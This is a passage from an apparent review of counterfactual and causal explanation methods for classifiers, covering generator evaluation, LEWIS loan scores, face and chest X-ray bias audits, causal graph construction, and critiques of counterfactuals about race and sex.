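| Reversibility | Changing the concepts and changing them back returns the original | Distance between the two pictures |

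Good scores on two of these measures mean little without a good score on the third. A generator that always returns the original image has perfect composition and reversibility, but in Monteiro and colleagues' test with colored digits, it produced the requested digit only 10.5 percent of the time, about chance. An autoencoder without its encoder, which draws a new image from the concepts alone, produced the right digit 97 percent of the time but lost everything else about the original. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore concludes that the measures can identify a best generator only when it is clearly ahead on all three.

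Rasal and colleagues' results for handwritten digits show how rarely that happens. Here the requested change was to the digit itself, and the errors are pixel differences in hundredths of the brightness range:

| Generator | Composition error | Correct digit | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SCM's autoencoder | 1.81 | 94.9% | 2.44 |
| Autoencoder with several latent layers | 0.008 | 95.3% | 1.62 |
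| Diffusion, semantic abduction, no guidance | 0.14 | 83.0% | 5.60 |
| Same, g = 1.5 | 0.94 | 97.7% | 4.33 |
| Same, g = 4.5 | 2.87 | 99.9% | 6.15 |

The layered autoencoder was better than Deep SCM's on all three measures. It preserved the original better than the guided diffusion models did, but made the requested change less reliably. In a simpler test, the older diffusion system DiffSCM preserved the original very well but produced the correct digit only 17 percent of the time.

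Effectiveness is probably the most important property for explanations, because if an edit fails, the prediction stays the same, just as it would if the concept had no influence. Rasal and colleagues used their generator to remove small skin markers from mammograms, because earlier work had found that cancer classifiers can learn to rely on them. It removed 95 percent of the triangular markers and 92 percent of the circular ones. In the remaining cases, a classifier that depended on the marker would give the same prediction as before, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the marker did not matter.

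Effectiveness is also the hardest of the three to measure, because the classifier that detects the concepts can be wrong. Monteiro and colleagues trained such classifiers on digits whose colors mostly matched, and their digit-recognition accuracy fell from 99.2 to 90.7 percent. Resampling the training data raised it to 96.7 percent. The ranking of the generators hardly changed, so a flawed classifier may be good enough for choosing between generators. Judging whether one face looks old is harder, especially when the black box is itself an age classifier, because a second age classifier trained on the same photographs could easily make the same mistakes.

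Later work has added stricter tests. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) also measures realism and minimality, which is whether only what the intervention required changed. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests comparing different routes to the same result. Aging a face and then giving it glasses should produce the same picture as making both changes at once. Errors can also build up when a model redraws an image repeatedly. When one of Monteiro and colleagues' autoencoders redrew a digit with nothing changed, its composition error was 6.0 after one round and 17.4 after ten. The latter is close to the 19.0 of the version with no encoder, so hardly anything of the original was left.

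### How generator errors lead to wrong explanations

All these scores are averages over many pictures, but a local explanation can depend on a single one. For the woman in the opening example, the total of 0.121 depends mostly on the picture that shows her as old without gray hair or glasses, which the network classified as young. If StarGAN failed to age her face enough, and the network would have classified a properly aged face as old, the correct total is 1, and the explanation would change from "age would probably not have mattered" to "age would certainly have been enough."

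The opposite error occurs when a generator has learned two concepts as one. If StarGAN had added some gray to the hair in that same picture, the network might have returned "old", and the total would again have been 1. The explanation would then attribute the hair's effect to age. Rasal and colleagues had a similar problem in early experiments, when making people smile sometimes removed their hair or glasses. An explanation based on those pictures could have attributed to smiling a change caused by the missing glasses. The researchers reduced the problem by giving the generator four more attributes, including baldness and hats, and holding those fixed.

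Bjøru and colleagues point to a version that is harder to notice, in which the second property is not on the list. Suppose that older people in the photographs wear neckties more often, that the age classifier has learned to rely on neckties, and that the generator adds one whenever it makes someone old. The explanation will show a strong effect of age but omit neckties, which an investigator would want to know about. The risk is greatest when the black box and the generator learn from the same photographs, as they did here, because both can pick up the same accidental pattern.

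Another error comes from reducing age to two values. StarGAN has learned what typical young and old faces look like, and it moves every face toward one of them, even when the age is supposed to stay the same. Among people labeled young, children come out older and those approaching old age come out younger. For example, the network might classify a 50-year-old woman with glasses as old although her label is young. An investigator asks whether it would have classified her as young without the glasses. StarGAN removes them but also takes a few years off her face, the network returns "young", and the explanation attributes the change to the glasses. Bjøru and colleagues warn that this error is especially likely for misclassified people, whose cases are often the ones that most need explaining.

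Dash and colleagues compare the edited picture with a redrawn version in which the concept is unchanged, which would reveal any shift in age caused by the redrawing itself. If StarGAN redraws the woman with her glasses still on and the network already returns "young", the glasses were not the reason. Bjøru and colleagues compare the edited pictures with the prediction for the original photograph, so their calculation lacks this check. They assume that the shift in age was negligible for the people they chose.

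Redrawing does not help with flaws that appear only with the new concept value. StarGAN's gray-haired pictures are of poor quality, presumably because the data contain too few examples, and a redrawn picture of the young man with his own hair color would not have this flaw. Small unrelated changes can be enough to alter a prediction. When Dash and colleagues brightened pictures of faces, a classifier that predicts attractiveness changed its answer in 19 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent when they made the hair black. One way to isolate the effect of bad drawing would be to have the generator redraw photographs of people who already have gray hair and check whether the network classifies the drawings as old more often than the photographs.

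## What has the method shown about real classifiers?

### Loan decisions

Drawing errors do not arise when a black box makes its decisions from a table, because no generator is needed. LEWIS, the system that Galhotra and colleagues built for such tables, compares a better value of an attribute A, written a, with a worse one, a′. It calculates three scores:

necessity = P(refused under do(A = a′), given A = a and approved)

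sufficiency = P(approved under do(A = a), given A = a′ and refused)

necessity and sufficiency = P(approved under do(A = a) and refused under do(A = a′))

Necessity applies to people who have the better value and got the loan, while sufficiency applies to people who have the worse value and were refused. The two scores can differ widely. If an algorithm refuses everyone without a bank account, having one is entirely necessary for approval, but opening one would help few of those refused, since most have other problems too. The third score covers all applicants and can rank attributes by overall importance.

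LEWIS estimates these scores from records of past inputs and decisions, a causal graph, and the assumption that a better value never turns an approval into a refusal. Suppose an algorithm approves 40 percent of applicants with a poor credit history, and would approve 70 percent of them if their history were good. Under the assumption, everyone already approved would still be approved, so the extra 30 points come from the 60 percent who were refused. The sufficiency of a good credit history is therefore 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.5.

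Estimating the 70 percent requires the graph. Applicants who really have a good history might be approved 85 percent of the time, partly because they are older and have saved more. If the graph shows that age affects both credit history and savings, the calculation has to compare applicants of the same age. Using the 85 percent directly would raise the sufficiency to 0.75 and attribute some of age's influence to credit history.

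In the German credit records, Maeve's 28 percent is a sufficiency score for a single applicant. A change that overturns many refusals across all applicants may still be unlikely to overturn hers.

Galhotra and colleagues compared LEWIS with two popular methods that do not use a causal graph. LIME fits a simple model to the algorithm's outputs on slightly altered inputs, and SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each one contributes on average. Suppose a lender's algorithm uses savings but does not use age. In their usual forms, LIME and SHAP give age little or no weight, because changing age alone does not change the output. If the graph has an arrow from age to savings, LEWIS gives age a positive score, because the same applicant would have had more savings if older. LEWIS can also score an attribute that the algorithm never receives. A programmer can use LIME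 or SHAP to find out which columns the algorithm uses, but a regulator who wants to know whether young people are at a disadvantage needs the kind of score LEWIS gives.

Galhotra and colleagues consider LEWIS's explanations better on real data, but nobody knows the true effects there, so they also tested it on synthetic data, where the correct scores are known. They found its explanations correct. This is good evidence that the calculation works, but not that any causal graph drawn for a real lender is right. Anadiotis, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper*, later reran the experiments and reproduced the key findings, with small numerical differences. The rerun used the original code and data, so it didn't test the causal assumptions. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) applies LEWIS's scores to credit rating with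 a graph learned from data, so errors in the graph carry over into the scores.

### Skin color and attractiveness

Dash and colleagues used ImageCFGen to audit a network that predicts whether a face in CelebA is labeled attractive. They took 10,000 test photographs and generated up to seven edited versions of each, leaving out edits that would add something the person already had. For each kind of edit they calculated

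bias = P(output changes to attractive) − P(output changes to unattractive)

The scale runs from −1 to 1, and they treat anything beyond 0.05 in either direction as significant. The last row shows an ordinary adjustment of the picture, which they included for comparison:

| Edit | Predictions that changed | Share of changes toward attractive | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
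| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Bangs | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |
| Brighter picture | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

Adding pale skin to a change of hair color raises the bias by 0.09 to 0.14. (Dash and colleagues once describe the result for blond hair and pale skin as a shift toward unattractive, but their table and conclusion show a shift toward attractive.) Brightening the pictures moved predictions in both directions about equally, so brightness alone does not explain the effect. When the researchers ranked the attributes by influence, pale skin did most to make the network classify a face as attractive, and baldness did most to prevent it. They found no bias for wearing a necklace.

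They also describe the network as biased on hair color. The table supports this claim less well, since none of the three colors passes the threshold without pale skin. Brown hair comes closest, at 0.041.

An attribute can influence a classifier's predictions even when its measured bias is near zero. Bangs changed more than a tenth of the predictions, but the changes in the two directions nearly canceled out. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing a sensitive attribute not change the decision about any individual. Dash and colleagues argue that a classifier with zero bias on this measure meets that standard, but the measure is an average, which can be zero even if many individual decisions change.

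The causal graph made no difference to these results because Dash and colleagues assumed that none of the edited attributes affects another. Each edit therefore changed only the intended attribute. They left gender out because social conventions make its effects hard to represent in a graph. In a separate test, they let age affect gray hair, glasses and a receding hairline. Making people old gave a bias of −0.136, and making them young gave 0.087. They did not report the figures for age alone, so it is unclear how much the graph contributed.

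They then retrained the network to reduce the bias, adding a penalty to the usual training objective:

classification error + λ × (score for the redrawn picture − score for the edited picture)²

The score is the network's raw output before it becomes a probability. The penalty is zero if pale skin makes no difference to the score. With λ set to 1, the bias for black hair and pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, and for brown hair and pale skin from 0.154 to 0.012. For blond hair and pale skin, it went from 0.077 to −0.041, slightly past zero. Accuracy barely changed, going from 82.6 to 82.3 percent.

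This is a large improvement with a small drawback, but ImageCFGen produced the edited pictures for both the retraining and the measurement. If ImageCFGen also smooths skin when making it paler, the network may have learned to ignore that combination and still treat real differences in skin color unequally. Dash and colleagues call their work an early prototype unsuitable for deployment.

In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) calculated LEWIS's necessity and sufficiency scores for another attractiveness classifier trained on CelebA. They used 200 generated faces and six attributes, including makeup, baldness and age. To check the scores, they first explained a logistic regression whose weights they could read. Makeup and youth had large positive weights in that model, and adding them also had the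 highest sufficiency scores. For the actual neural network, adding makeup, blond hair or youth was most likely to change "unattractive" to "attractive".

Alipour and colleagues also assumed that the attributes do not affect one another, but their generator changed other attributes along with the intended one. They welcome this as more realistic. However, if adding makeup also made a face look younger, the score for makeup would include the effect of looking younger. They acknowledge that their method does not separate the attributes well and suggest learning a causal model to fix this.

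### Gray hair, glasses and age

Bjøru and colleagues did have a causal model of the attributes, and they compared the results with and without it. Their age classifier is a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, with an accuracy above 80 percent. Besides the individual cases described earlier, they averaged the probability of sufficiency over people in a test set of 2,000 photographs. Each average covers only people whom the network classified as young and who did not already have the new concept value:

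| Change | Probability that the output changes from young to old |
|---|---|
| Making the person old | 0.972 |
| Adding gray hair | 0.318 |
| Adding glasses | 0.002 |
| Removing makeup | 0.000 |

The network therefore responds to the older face as it should for nearly everyone except the woman in the opening example, whose probability for a change of age was 0.121, and a few others like her.

The result for gray hair is harder to judge, because gray hair is real evidence of age and a network that uses it is not necessarily at fault. But changing this one feature overturned the prediction for almost a third of the people, which suggests that the network could misclassify young people with gray hair. Bjøru and colleagues see this as a reason to check the classifier for bias before anyone deploys it. Part of the effect may come from the poorer quality of the pictures with gray hair.

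The effect differs a great deal between groups. It is 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women, and in both cases it is higher for people with glasses:

| People classified as young, without gray hair | Number | Probability that gray hair changes the output to old |
|---|---|---|
| Men with glasses | 43 | 0.814 |
| Men without glasses | 476 | 0.559 |
| Women with glasses | 15 | 0.400 |
| Women without glasses | 971 | 0.177 |

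Each person's probability is either 0 or 1 here, so the 0.400 for women with glasses means the output changed for six of 15 women. With so few women, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.20 to 0.64. The output changed for 35 of the 43 men with glasses, and the difference between their figure and that of the other men is harder to explain by chance.

Even a reliable difference between groups would not show that gender or glasses caused it. The researchers changed each person's hair, but they compared men with women and people who wear glasses with people who do not. Men in CelebA are older on average, so many of the men whom the network classified as young may already have been close enough to the boundary that any sign of age would change the classification. To find out whether glasses strengthen the effect of gray hair, an investigator would have to add both to the same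 faces.

### Where the graph changed the answer

The same researchers repeated some calculations with the concepts treated as independent. The third row of the table below comes from the attractiveness classifier, and covers young women without makeup whom it classified as unattractive:

| Change | With the causal graph | Concepts treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Adding gray hair | 0.318 | 0.318 |
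| Making the person old | 0.972 | 0.966 |
| Adding makeup | 0.410 | 0.353 |
| Making the woman in the opening example old | 0.121 | 0 |

The two figures for gray hair must be equal, because gray hair affects no other concept in the model. For age, changing the face alone was already enough for 96.6 percent of the people, so gray hair or glasses could matter only for the other 3.4 percent. The woman in the opening example is one of them, and for her the graph accounts for the entire answer. Comparing averages can therefore make the graph look unimportant even when it determines the explanation for some individuals.

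Makeup is the clearest case of the graph changing an average. In the causal model, makeup affects whether a woman's nose looks pointy and whether her eyebrows look arched. CelebA's labels describe how a face looks in the photograph, so shading could plausibly change whether a nose is labelled pointy. Most of the increase from 0.353 to 0.410 probably comes from the nose, because a pointy nose alone would change the output for young women with probability 0.350, compared with only 0.034 for arched eyebrows. All the equations that fit the graph and the data give at least 0.401, so the increase does not depend on one particular choice of equations.

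The result depends on the arrow from makeup to nose shape. If women with pointy noses were simply more likely to be photographed in makeup, adding makeup would leave the nose unchanged and 0.353 would be the right figure. The difference of 0.057 measures what the arrow adds to the explanation but is not evidence that the arrow is correct.

### Arched eyebrows and TCAV

Bjøru and colleagues also ran TCAV on the attractiveness classifier. For each concept, it finds a direction v in the network's internal activity that separates photographs with the concept from photographs without it, and then calculates

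TCAV score = share of pictures for which a tiny step along v raises the score for "attractive"

The results for people whom the network classified as unattractive look very different from the probabilities of sufficiency, which cover only the young people among them:

| Change | Sufficiency, women | Sufficiency, men | TCAV, women | TCAV, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
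| Removing arched eyebrows | 0.085 | 0.214 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Adding a pointy nose | 0.350 | 0.306 | 0.660 | 0.646 |
| Removing a big nose | 0.574 | 0.147 | 0.745 | 0.714 |
| Adding a smile | 0.242 | 0.181 | 0.642 | 0.588 |
| Adding stubble | 0.139 | 0.117 | 0.256 | 0.251 |

Arched eyebrows have the highest TCAV score in the table for making the network classify a woman as attractive, 0.995, but their probability of sufficiency is only 0.034. This gap is not evidence that TCAV is wrong, because TCAV counts how often the concept raises the network's score for "attractive", however small the increase. If arched eyebrows raised the probability of "attractive" from 0.20 to 0.21 in every photograph, the TCAV score would be 1 and the probability of sufficiency would be 0, because no picture would cross the decision boundary.

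Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV may also be picking up other concepts. Women with arched eyebrows often wear makeup, so the direction v may partly represent makeup, whereas Bjøru and colleagues' generator is supposed to change only the eyebrows. TCAV is known to have been misled this way by Goyal and colleagues' colored bars, but that doesn't establish that it happened here.

The disagreement is more serious for removing arched eyebrows. If adding them nearly always raises the score, removing them should nearly always lower it, and should hardly ever turn "unattractive" into "attractive". Yet removing them did this for 8.5 percent of the women and 21.4 percent of the men. The difference between a small increase in the score and a change of output cannot explain this. Either a tiny step along v is a poor guide to a full change of eyebrows, or the generator changed something else in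 the face as well. Checking the network's scores for the edited pictures, not only whether its output changed, would help to tell these apart, as would redrawing the same faces with their eyebrows unchanged.

One result gives some reason to suspect the generator, StarGAN. Adding stubble supposedly makes the network reclassify 14 percent of the unattractive young women as attractive, but none of the women in this comparison originally had stubble. StarGAN was probably trained on almost no images of women with stubble, and it may have made some other change that affected the network's output.

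The probabilities of sufficiency differ from TCAV because they are calculated by editing pictures and counting changes in the output, not because of the causal graph. Bjøru and colleagues chose concepts for this comparison that have no descendants in the model, so the probabilities would be the same if every concept were independent. An investigator could make the same comparison without a causal model, as long as the generator could change one concept at a time.

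### Grad-CAM's highlighted regions

Grad-CAM, by contrast, uses the network's internal gradients to find the areas of the image that contributed most to its actual output. Its result in the earlier example does not conflict with the gray-hair counterfactual, because the man's chin was evidence of youth in the original photograph and gray hair would have been evidence of age that the photograph lacked.

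Similarly, Grad-CAM highlighted the area around the eyes of the woman beside him, but adding glasses there did not change the prediction. A network can rely on an area without every change there affecting its prediction. For example, it might have relied on the smooth skin under her eyes, which glasses would leave visible.

Bjøru and colleagues also ran Grad-CAM on the woman in the opening example. It highlighted the area around the eyes in her original photograph, and the forehead and chin in the older version that the network still classified as young. An investigator can then check whether StarGAN aged the forehead and chin convincingly. If it left them smooth, the fault may lie in the picture, but if they look old, the network is more likely to be at fault. Grad-CAM can therefore help to check a counterfactual explanation, but it cannot replace one.

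### Handwritten digits and chest X-rays

Most other applications test the generators or look for bias across many cases. One test used a version of Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with measured stroke thickness and brightness, in which researchers had made thickness affect brightness. When Dash and colleagues made a digit thicker, ImageCFGen also changed its brightness, as the causal graph requires. When they changed which digit was shown, the thickness and brightness stayed the same. A separate classifier recognized the intended digit in 97.3 percent of the edited pictures, close to its 98.3 percent accuracy on ordinary ones. The experiment showed that the graph affected the pictures, but it did not explain any classifier's decisions.

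Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, test whether networks that diagnose chest X-rays rely on a patient's sex or race. They generate a second version of each X-ray with one of these attributes changed and the rest of the image kept as close to the original as possible. They then use a statistical test to check whether the predictions differ systematically between the two sets. On two large collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the test detected about 96 percent of cases in which the network was strongly biased. It raised a false alarm about 15 percent of the time for the least biased networks, and for 22 percent of fair networks on synthetic data.

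Suppose 10 of 100 networks are biased. With the synthetic error rates, the test would flag nearly all 10, but also about 20 of the 90 fair ones, so about two out of three alarms would be false. The test is therefore more useful for deciding which networks to examine further than for concluding that a particular network is biased. It also doesn't use a causal graph of the concepts. Ma and colleagues assume that the rest of the X-ray is independent of the attribute they change, but sex, for example, affects lung size.

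*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) includes lung size among the causes of the image, along with sex, age, race and fluid around the lungs. Its experiments generate 16 versions of each patient's X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages between 20 and 90. To test whether the method can find bias, the researchers built one set of predictors that adds a fixed amount to the raw score of every female patient. When that amount is 1, a woman whose estimated risk of disease should be 50 percent gets 73 percent. Comparing the predictions for the same patient as a man and as a woman can detect this bias. A common check, which measures how well a predictor ranks sick patients above healthy ones within each sex, cannot detect it, because adding the same amount to every woman's score doesn't change their order.

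The investigator needs the causal graph when changing the patient's age. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* uses a causal model of chest X-rays in which age affects whether a patient has fluid around the lungs. Changing a patient's age from 30 to 80 may therefore add fluid to the image, and a network that detects fluid should then change its prediction. To test whether the network is biased against older patients, the investigator has to change the age while holding the fluid fixed. Otherwise, even a perfectly accurate network will appear to depend on age.

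## Where do the concepts and the causal graph come from?

An investigator can hold lung fluid fixed while changing a patient's age only if someone has listed fluid as a concept and drawn an arrow from age to fluid. Data can inform both decisions, but data alone is not enough to make either.

### Choosing the concepts

For each classifier, Bjøru and colleagues looked for the CelebA attributes that correlate most strongly with the label it predicts, "young" or "attractive". They kept the lists short because a causal model quickly becomes unmanageable as its concepts gain causes. Gray hair has two yes-or-no causes, so there are 16 possible rules for how they determine it. With three causes there would be 256 rules, and with four there would be 65,536.

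An explanation can omit a missing concept's influence, as with a hairline that stays fixed in the residual, or attribute it to another concept, as with the neckties that count as part of age. The explanation looks normal in both cases.

Bjøru and colleagues also warn against listing only the concepts that ought to guide the model. Suppose a bank wants to check its loan algorithm and lists only income, debts and payment history, because these are legitimate grounds for a decision. If the algorithm also relies on applicants' postcodes, no explanation will mention them. Each explanation may still be accurate, since a higher income would have led to approval, but the bank will not discover this fault.

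Choosing concepts by correlation partly avoids this bias, but the candidates are still limited to the 40 attributes that someone decided to label, and the ranking uses the labels rather than the network's outputs. Ranking attributes by their correlation with those outputs, especially the network's mistakes, would be a more direct way to look for faults.

In *CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a saliency method marks the patches of an image that contributed most to a network's prediction, and crowd workers name what they see there. These names become the concepts, and an algorithm then searches for causal relations between them and the prediction. For example, a network may have learned to recognize kitchens by a large white object, and therefore mistake a bathroom with a white sink for a kitchen. Few people would include "large white object" in a list of kitchen features, but a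 worker looking at the marked patch might suggest it. However, the patches are ambiguous, so two workers may describe the same one differently.

Bjøru and colleagues suggest sparse autoencoders as another source of concepts. These networks break down another network's internal activity into simpler features without using human labels. They could find concepts that nobody expected, but someone would still have to name the concepts, and the investigator would need access to the black box's internal activity.

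### Drawing the arrows

Bjøru and colleagues built their graphs with pgmpy, a software package for probabilistic and causal models. They used statistical tests to find pairs of concepts that depend on each other, and a language model to choose the more likely cause in each pair. They then overrode the result where they had reason to.

The tests cannot determine the direction of an arrow because opposite arrows can fit the same data. Suppose again that half of all women are old, and that 7.5 percent of old women and 0.1 percent of young women have gray hair. A model in which age causes gray hair reproduces these figures. So does a model in which hair color causes age, if 3.8 percent of women have gray hair and this makes 98.7 percent of them old, compared with 48.1 percent of the others. But the second model wrongly implies that dyeing a woman's hair gray would make her more likely to be old.

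A language model can easily get this case right. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that language models often repeat causal relations that are common in their training data and do not reason well about new ones. Repeating common relations may be good enough for familiar facts about faces, but it is a weaker basis for a graph of, say, gene activity.

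Bjøru and colleagues force age and gender to be independent, although the two are correlated in CelebA, where the men are older on average. They attribute this correlation to the way the photographs were collected. If they had drawn an arrow from gender to age, changing a young woman into a man would sometimes have made the person old as well, and the explanation would have counted the effect of an older face as an effect of gender.

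This matters even more because the classifier, the generator and much of the graph come from the same photographs. The classifier may have learned to treat being a man as evidence of being old. If the graph has an arrow from gender to age, an investigator can't tell whether the output changed because of this shortcut or because the causal model made the person older. Without the arrow, changing gender leaves age the same, so a change in the output points to the shortcut.

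Bjøru and colleagues consider this an important advantage of the method, since an expert can inspect each arrow and remove those that reflect an accident of the data. But the expert has to recognize those arrows, and removing them doesn't change the generator, which may still make a face look older when it changes it from a woman's to a man's.

Other arrows are harder to judge. The graph for the attractiveness classifier has an arrow from gender to smiling, which Bjøru and colleagues admit is open to dispute. The photographs are consistent with two explanations. Society may expect men and women to smile to different degrees, and people may form their habits accordingly, in which case the arrow is a reasonable shorthand for a longer chain of causes. Or the people who chose the photographs may have preferred smiling pictures of one gender, in which case there should be no arrow.

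Including an arrow from gender to smiling affects the explanation, because adding a smile is sometimes enough to make the network classify a person as attractive. With the arrow, part of that effect counts as an effect of gender. Bjøru and colleagues keep this arrow, and another from gender to makeup, because they assume that social expectations lead gender to influence both.

### Direct and total effects

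A concept's total effect on the output includes its effects through its descendants in the causal graph, while its direct effect excludes those. Bjøru and colleagues compare three graphs for age that differ in which other concepts they include.

Suppose that being old raises a network's score for "old" by 6 points: 2 through gray hair, 1 through glasses, and 3 through wrinkles and other physical signs. The three graphs then divide up the same 6 points differently:

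| Concepts on the list | Direct effect of age | Effect through other listed concepts | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Age, gray hair and glasses | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Age and every visible feature that it affects | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Treating the concepts as independent would give only the direct effect, which is 6, 3 or 0 here depending on the list. The total effect is 6 for every list, but getting it right still requires the correct arrows, as the gender and smiling example shows.

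Sometimes an investigator needs the direct effect, as when testing a chest X-ray network for bias against older patients. The investigator should then report the list of concepts with the result. In the middle row, for instance, age has an effect of 3 points apart from its effects through gray hair and glasses.

### A graph of how a language model reads a text

The arrows so far describe the world, running from age to gray hair, then to the photograph and finally to the prediction. They would be the same for any classifier. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues instead build a graph of how a language model interprets a text. Its arrows run from the text to the concepts the model infers from it, and then to the prediction.

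A causal graph of the model can differ from a causal graph of the world. For example, a migraine causes sensitivity to light, but when a model diagnoses a patient from a description, detecting sensitivity to light leads it to predict "migraine". In the model's graph, an arrow between two symptoms means that detecting one affects whether the model detects the other, whatever their relation in the body. A medical expert could correct a graph of the world, but correcting the model's graph requires experiments on the model.

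Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues use the model itself at almost every stage:

1. The model classifies the texts, and its answers replace the correct labels, because the aim is to explain the model's decisions, including its mistakes.
2. The model reads small batches of texts and proposes concepts that distinguish the classes. It then marks which classes, if any, each concept supports in each text. A headache, for example, might support both migraine and sinusitis. The method drops concepts that are usually absent or that usually support every class equally.
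3. The model rewrites the texts to produce new combinations of concepts.
4. A causal discovery algorithm, which allows concepts to influence each other in loops, infers the graph from the original and rewritten texts.

The rewriting is necessary because real texts cover few of the possible combinations. With three diseases, a concept can support any of eight sets of classes, including none and all three. Five concepts therefore have 8⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations, but the researchers had only 1,448 patient descriptions.

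Each original text starts a chain of counterfactuals. In one example, a patient has a strong headache that gets worse in the light, and the model has to edit the text so that sensitivity to light counts less toward migraine. It removes the remark about light and adds that the headache began this morning. The method accepts a new text if the intended concept has changed and no more than one or two others have. Otherwise, the model receives feedback and tries again, up to five times. The procedure goes through every concept in each of 11 rounds, so with five concepts, one text can produce up to 55 new ones.

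The limit on side effects keeps the edits precise, but it could bias the graph. If detecting a fever changes how the model interprets three other symptoms, the method will tend to reject the texts that would show this effect.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested the method on Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 14B, which are small or older models by the standards of late 2026. The tasks were diagnosing migraine, sinusitis or influenza from synthetic patient descriptions, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and choosing the better of two answers to a question from Reddit. They built a separate graph for each Reddit question, because a good answer about food has little in common with a good answer about programming.

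In the diagnosis task, all three models listed fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and sensitivity to light, and two added fatigue. These match symptoms used to create the descriptions, which is good evidence that the method can find relevant concepts. The causal arrows between these concepts differed from model to model. For film reviews, the only concept all three shared was enjoyment. Gemini's list also included sincerity and focus, while GPT-OSS's included tone and overall quality. The researchers conclude that the models reason differently, but they searched for concepts only once per model and acknowledge that different batches could have produced different lists. Some concepts also explain little, since a positive judgment of a film's overall quality is almost the same as a positive classification.

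Nobody knows the true graph of a model's perceptions, so the researchers tested whether the concepts with arrows into the prediction were good at predicting it. They fitted a simple regression to those concepts and compared its accuracy with the average for other sets of concepts, leaving out any set that contained all of them:

| Model | Diagnosis: graph / other sets | Film reviews: graph / other sets | Choosing answers: graph / other sets |
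|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 67% / 61% | 80% / 77% | 79% / 74% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67% / 59% | 84% / 78% | 83% / 78% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% / 56% | 80% / 75% | 64% / 62% |

The graph's concepts did better in every case, but only by 2 to 8 points, and an average over many sets is easy to beat. The regression also failed to reproduce about a third of the diagnoses. Some of these failures may be because a simple regression misses how the model combines symptoms, but the graph is still far from a complete account of the decisions.

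The researchers ran the same test on the concepts themselves, and the graph again did better. This does not confirm the direction of the arrows, because an effect can predict its cause just as well as a cause can predict its effect. As the chains grew longer, the graphs for Gemini and Qwen stopped changing, while GPT-OSS's continued to change slightly. This stability suggests that there was enough data, but a graph would also be stable if the model consistently made the same mistake when marking concepts.

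The graph describes how a model classifies texts in general. To explain one diagnosis with a structural counterfactual, an investigator would also need the equations that the arrows represent and the noise for that patient's text.

### Can gender and race be changed on their own?

All these graphs assume modularity, which means that each arrow represents a separate mechanism, so an intervention can change one and leave the others alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that modularity does not hold for gender and race.

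Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's first example is a graph that contains the concept "Catholic" along with attending Sunday Mass and accepting the authority of the pope. They think being Catholic neither causes these practices and beliefs nor is caused by them, because they are part of what Catholicism is. The relation is constitutive, like that between a water molecule and its atoms. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic, but if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, and there would be no reason to expect it to have the same effects.

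Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply their argument to a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal graph has a direct arrow from sex to admission and a path through choice of department. Holding the department fixed leaves the direct effect, which Judea Pearl interprets as intentional discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the social pattern in which men study mathematics and women study other subjects is part of what sex means in society, so an investigator cannot remove it and still be studying the same category.

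To show why this matters morally, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. That would be irrational and unkind, but it would not be discrimination in the usual sense, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Sex differs because it is tied to careers, status and expectations. A graph that isolates sex from all of these treats it as a trait like earlobe shape. They want diagrams that show what makes up a category, so that people can debate which treatment of its members is unfair.

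In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) extend the criticism to explanations of single decisions. An algorithm refuses a mortgage to Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000. The claim that she would have got the loan on an income of $60,000 is clear enough, but the claim that she would have got it if she had not been Latina is harder to interpret. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that switching race while keeping the person the same makes sense only if race is a biological trait, a view they reject as scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to switch, and if race is a product of history and power, it cannot be separated from the rest of Nora's life.

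A structural counterfactual that changes Nora's race can also change other facts about her, such as her income if the graph has an arrow from race to income. But as Kasirzadeh and Smart point out, someone has to decide which facts about her depend on her race, and that decision reflects a particular view of society. They do not rule out such counterfactuals altogether, but propose questions to answer first, including what the investigator takes race to be, whom they consulted, what they hold fixed and why, and whether the choice could cause harm.

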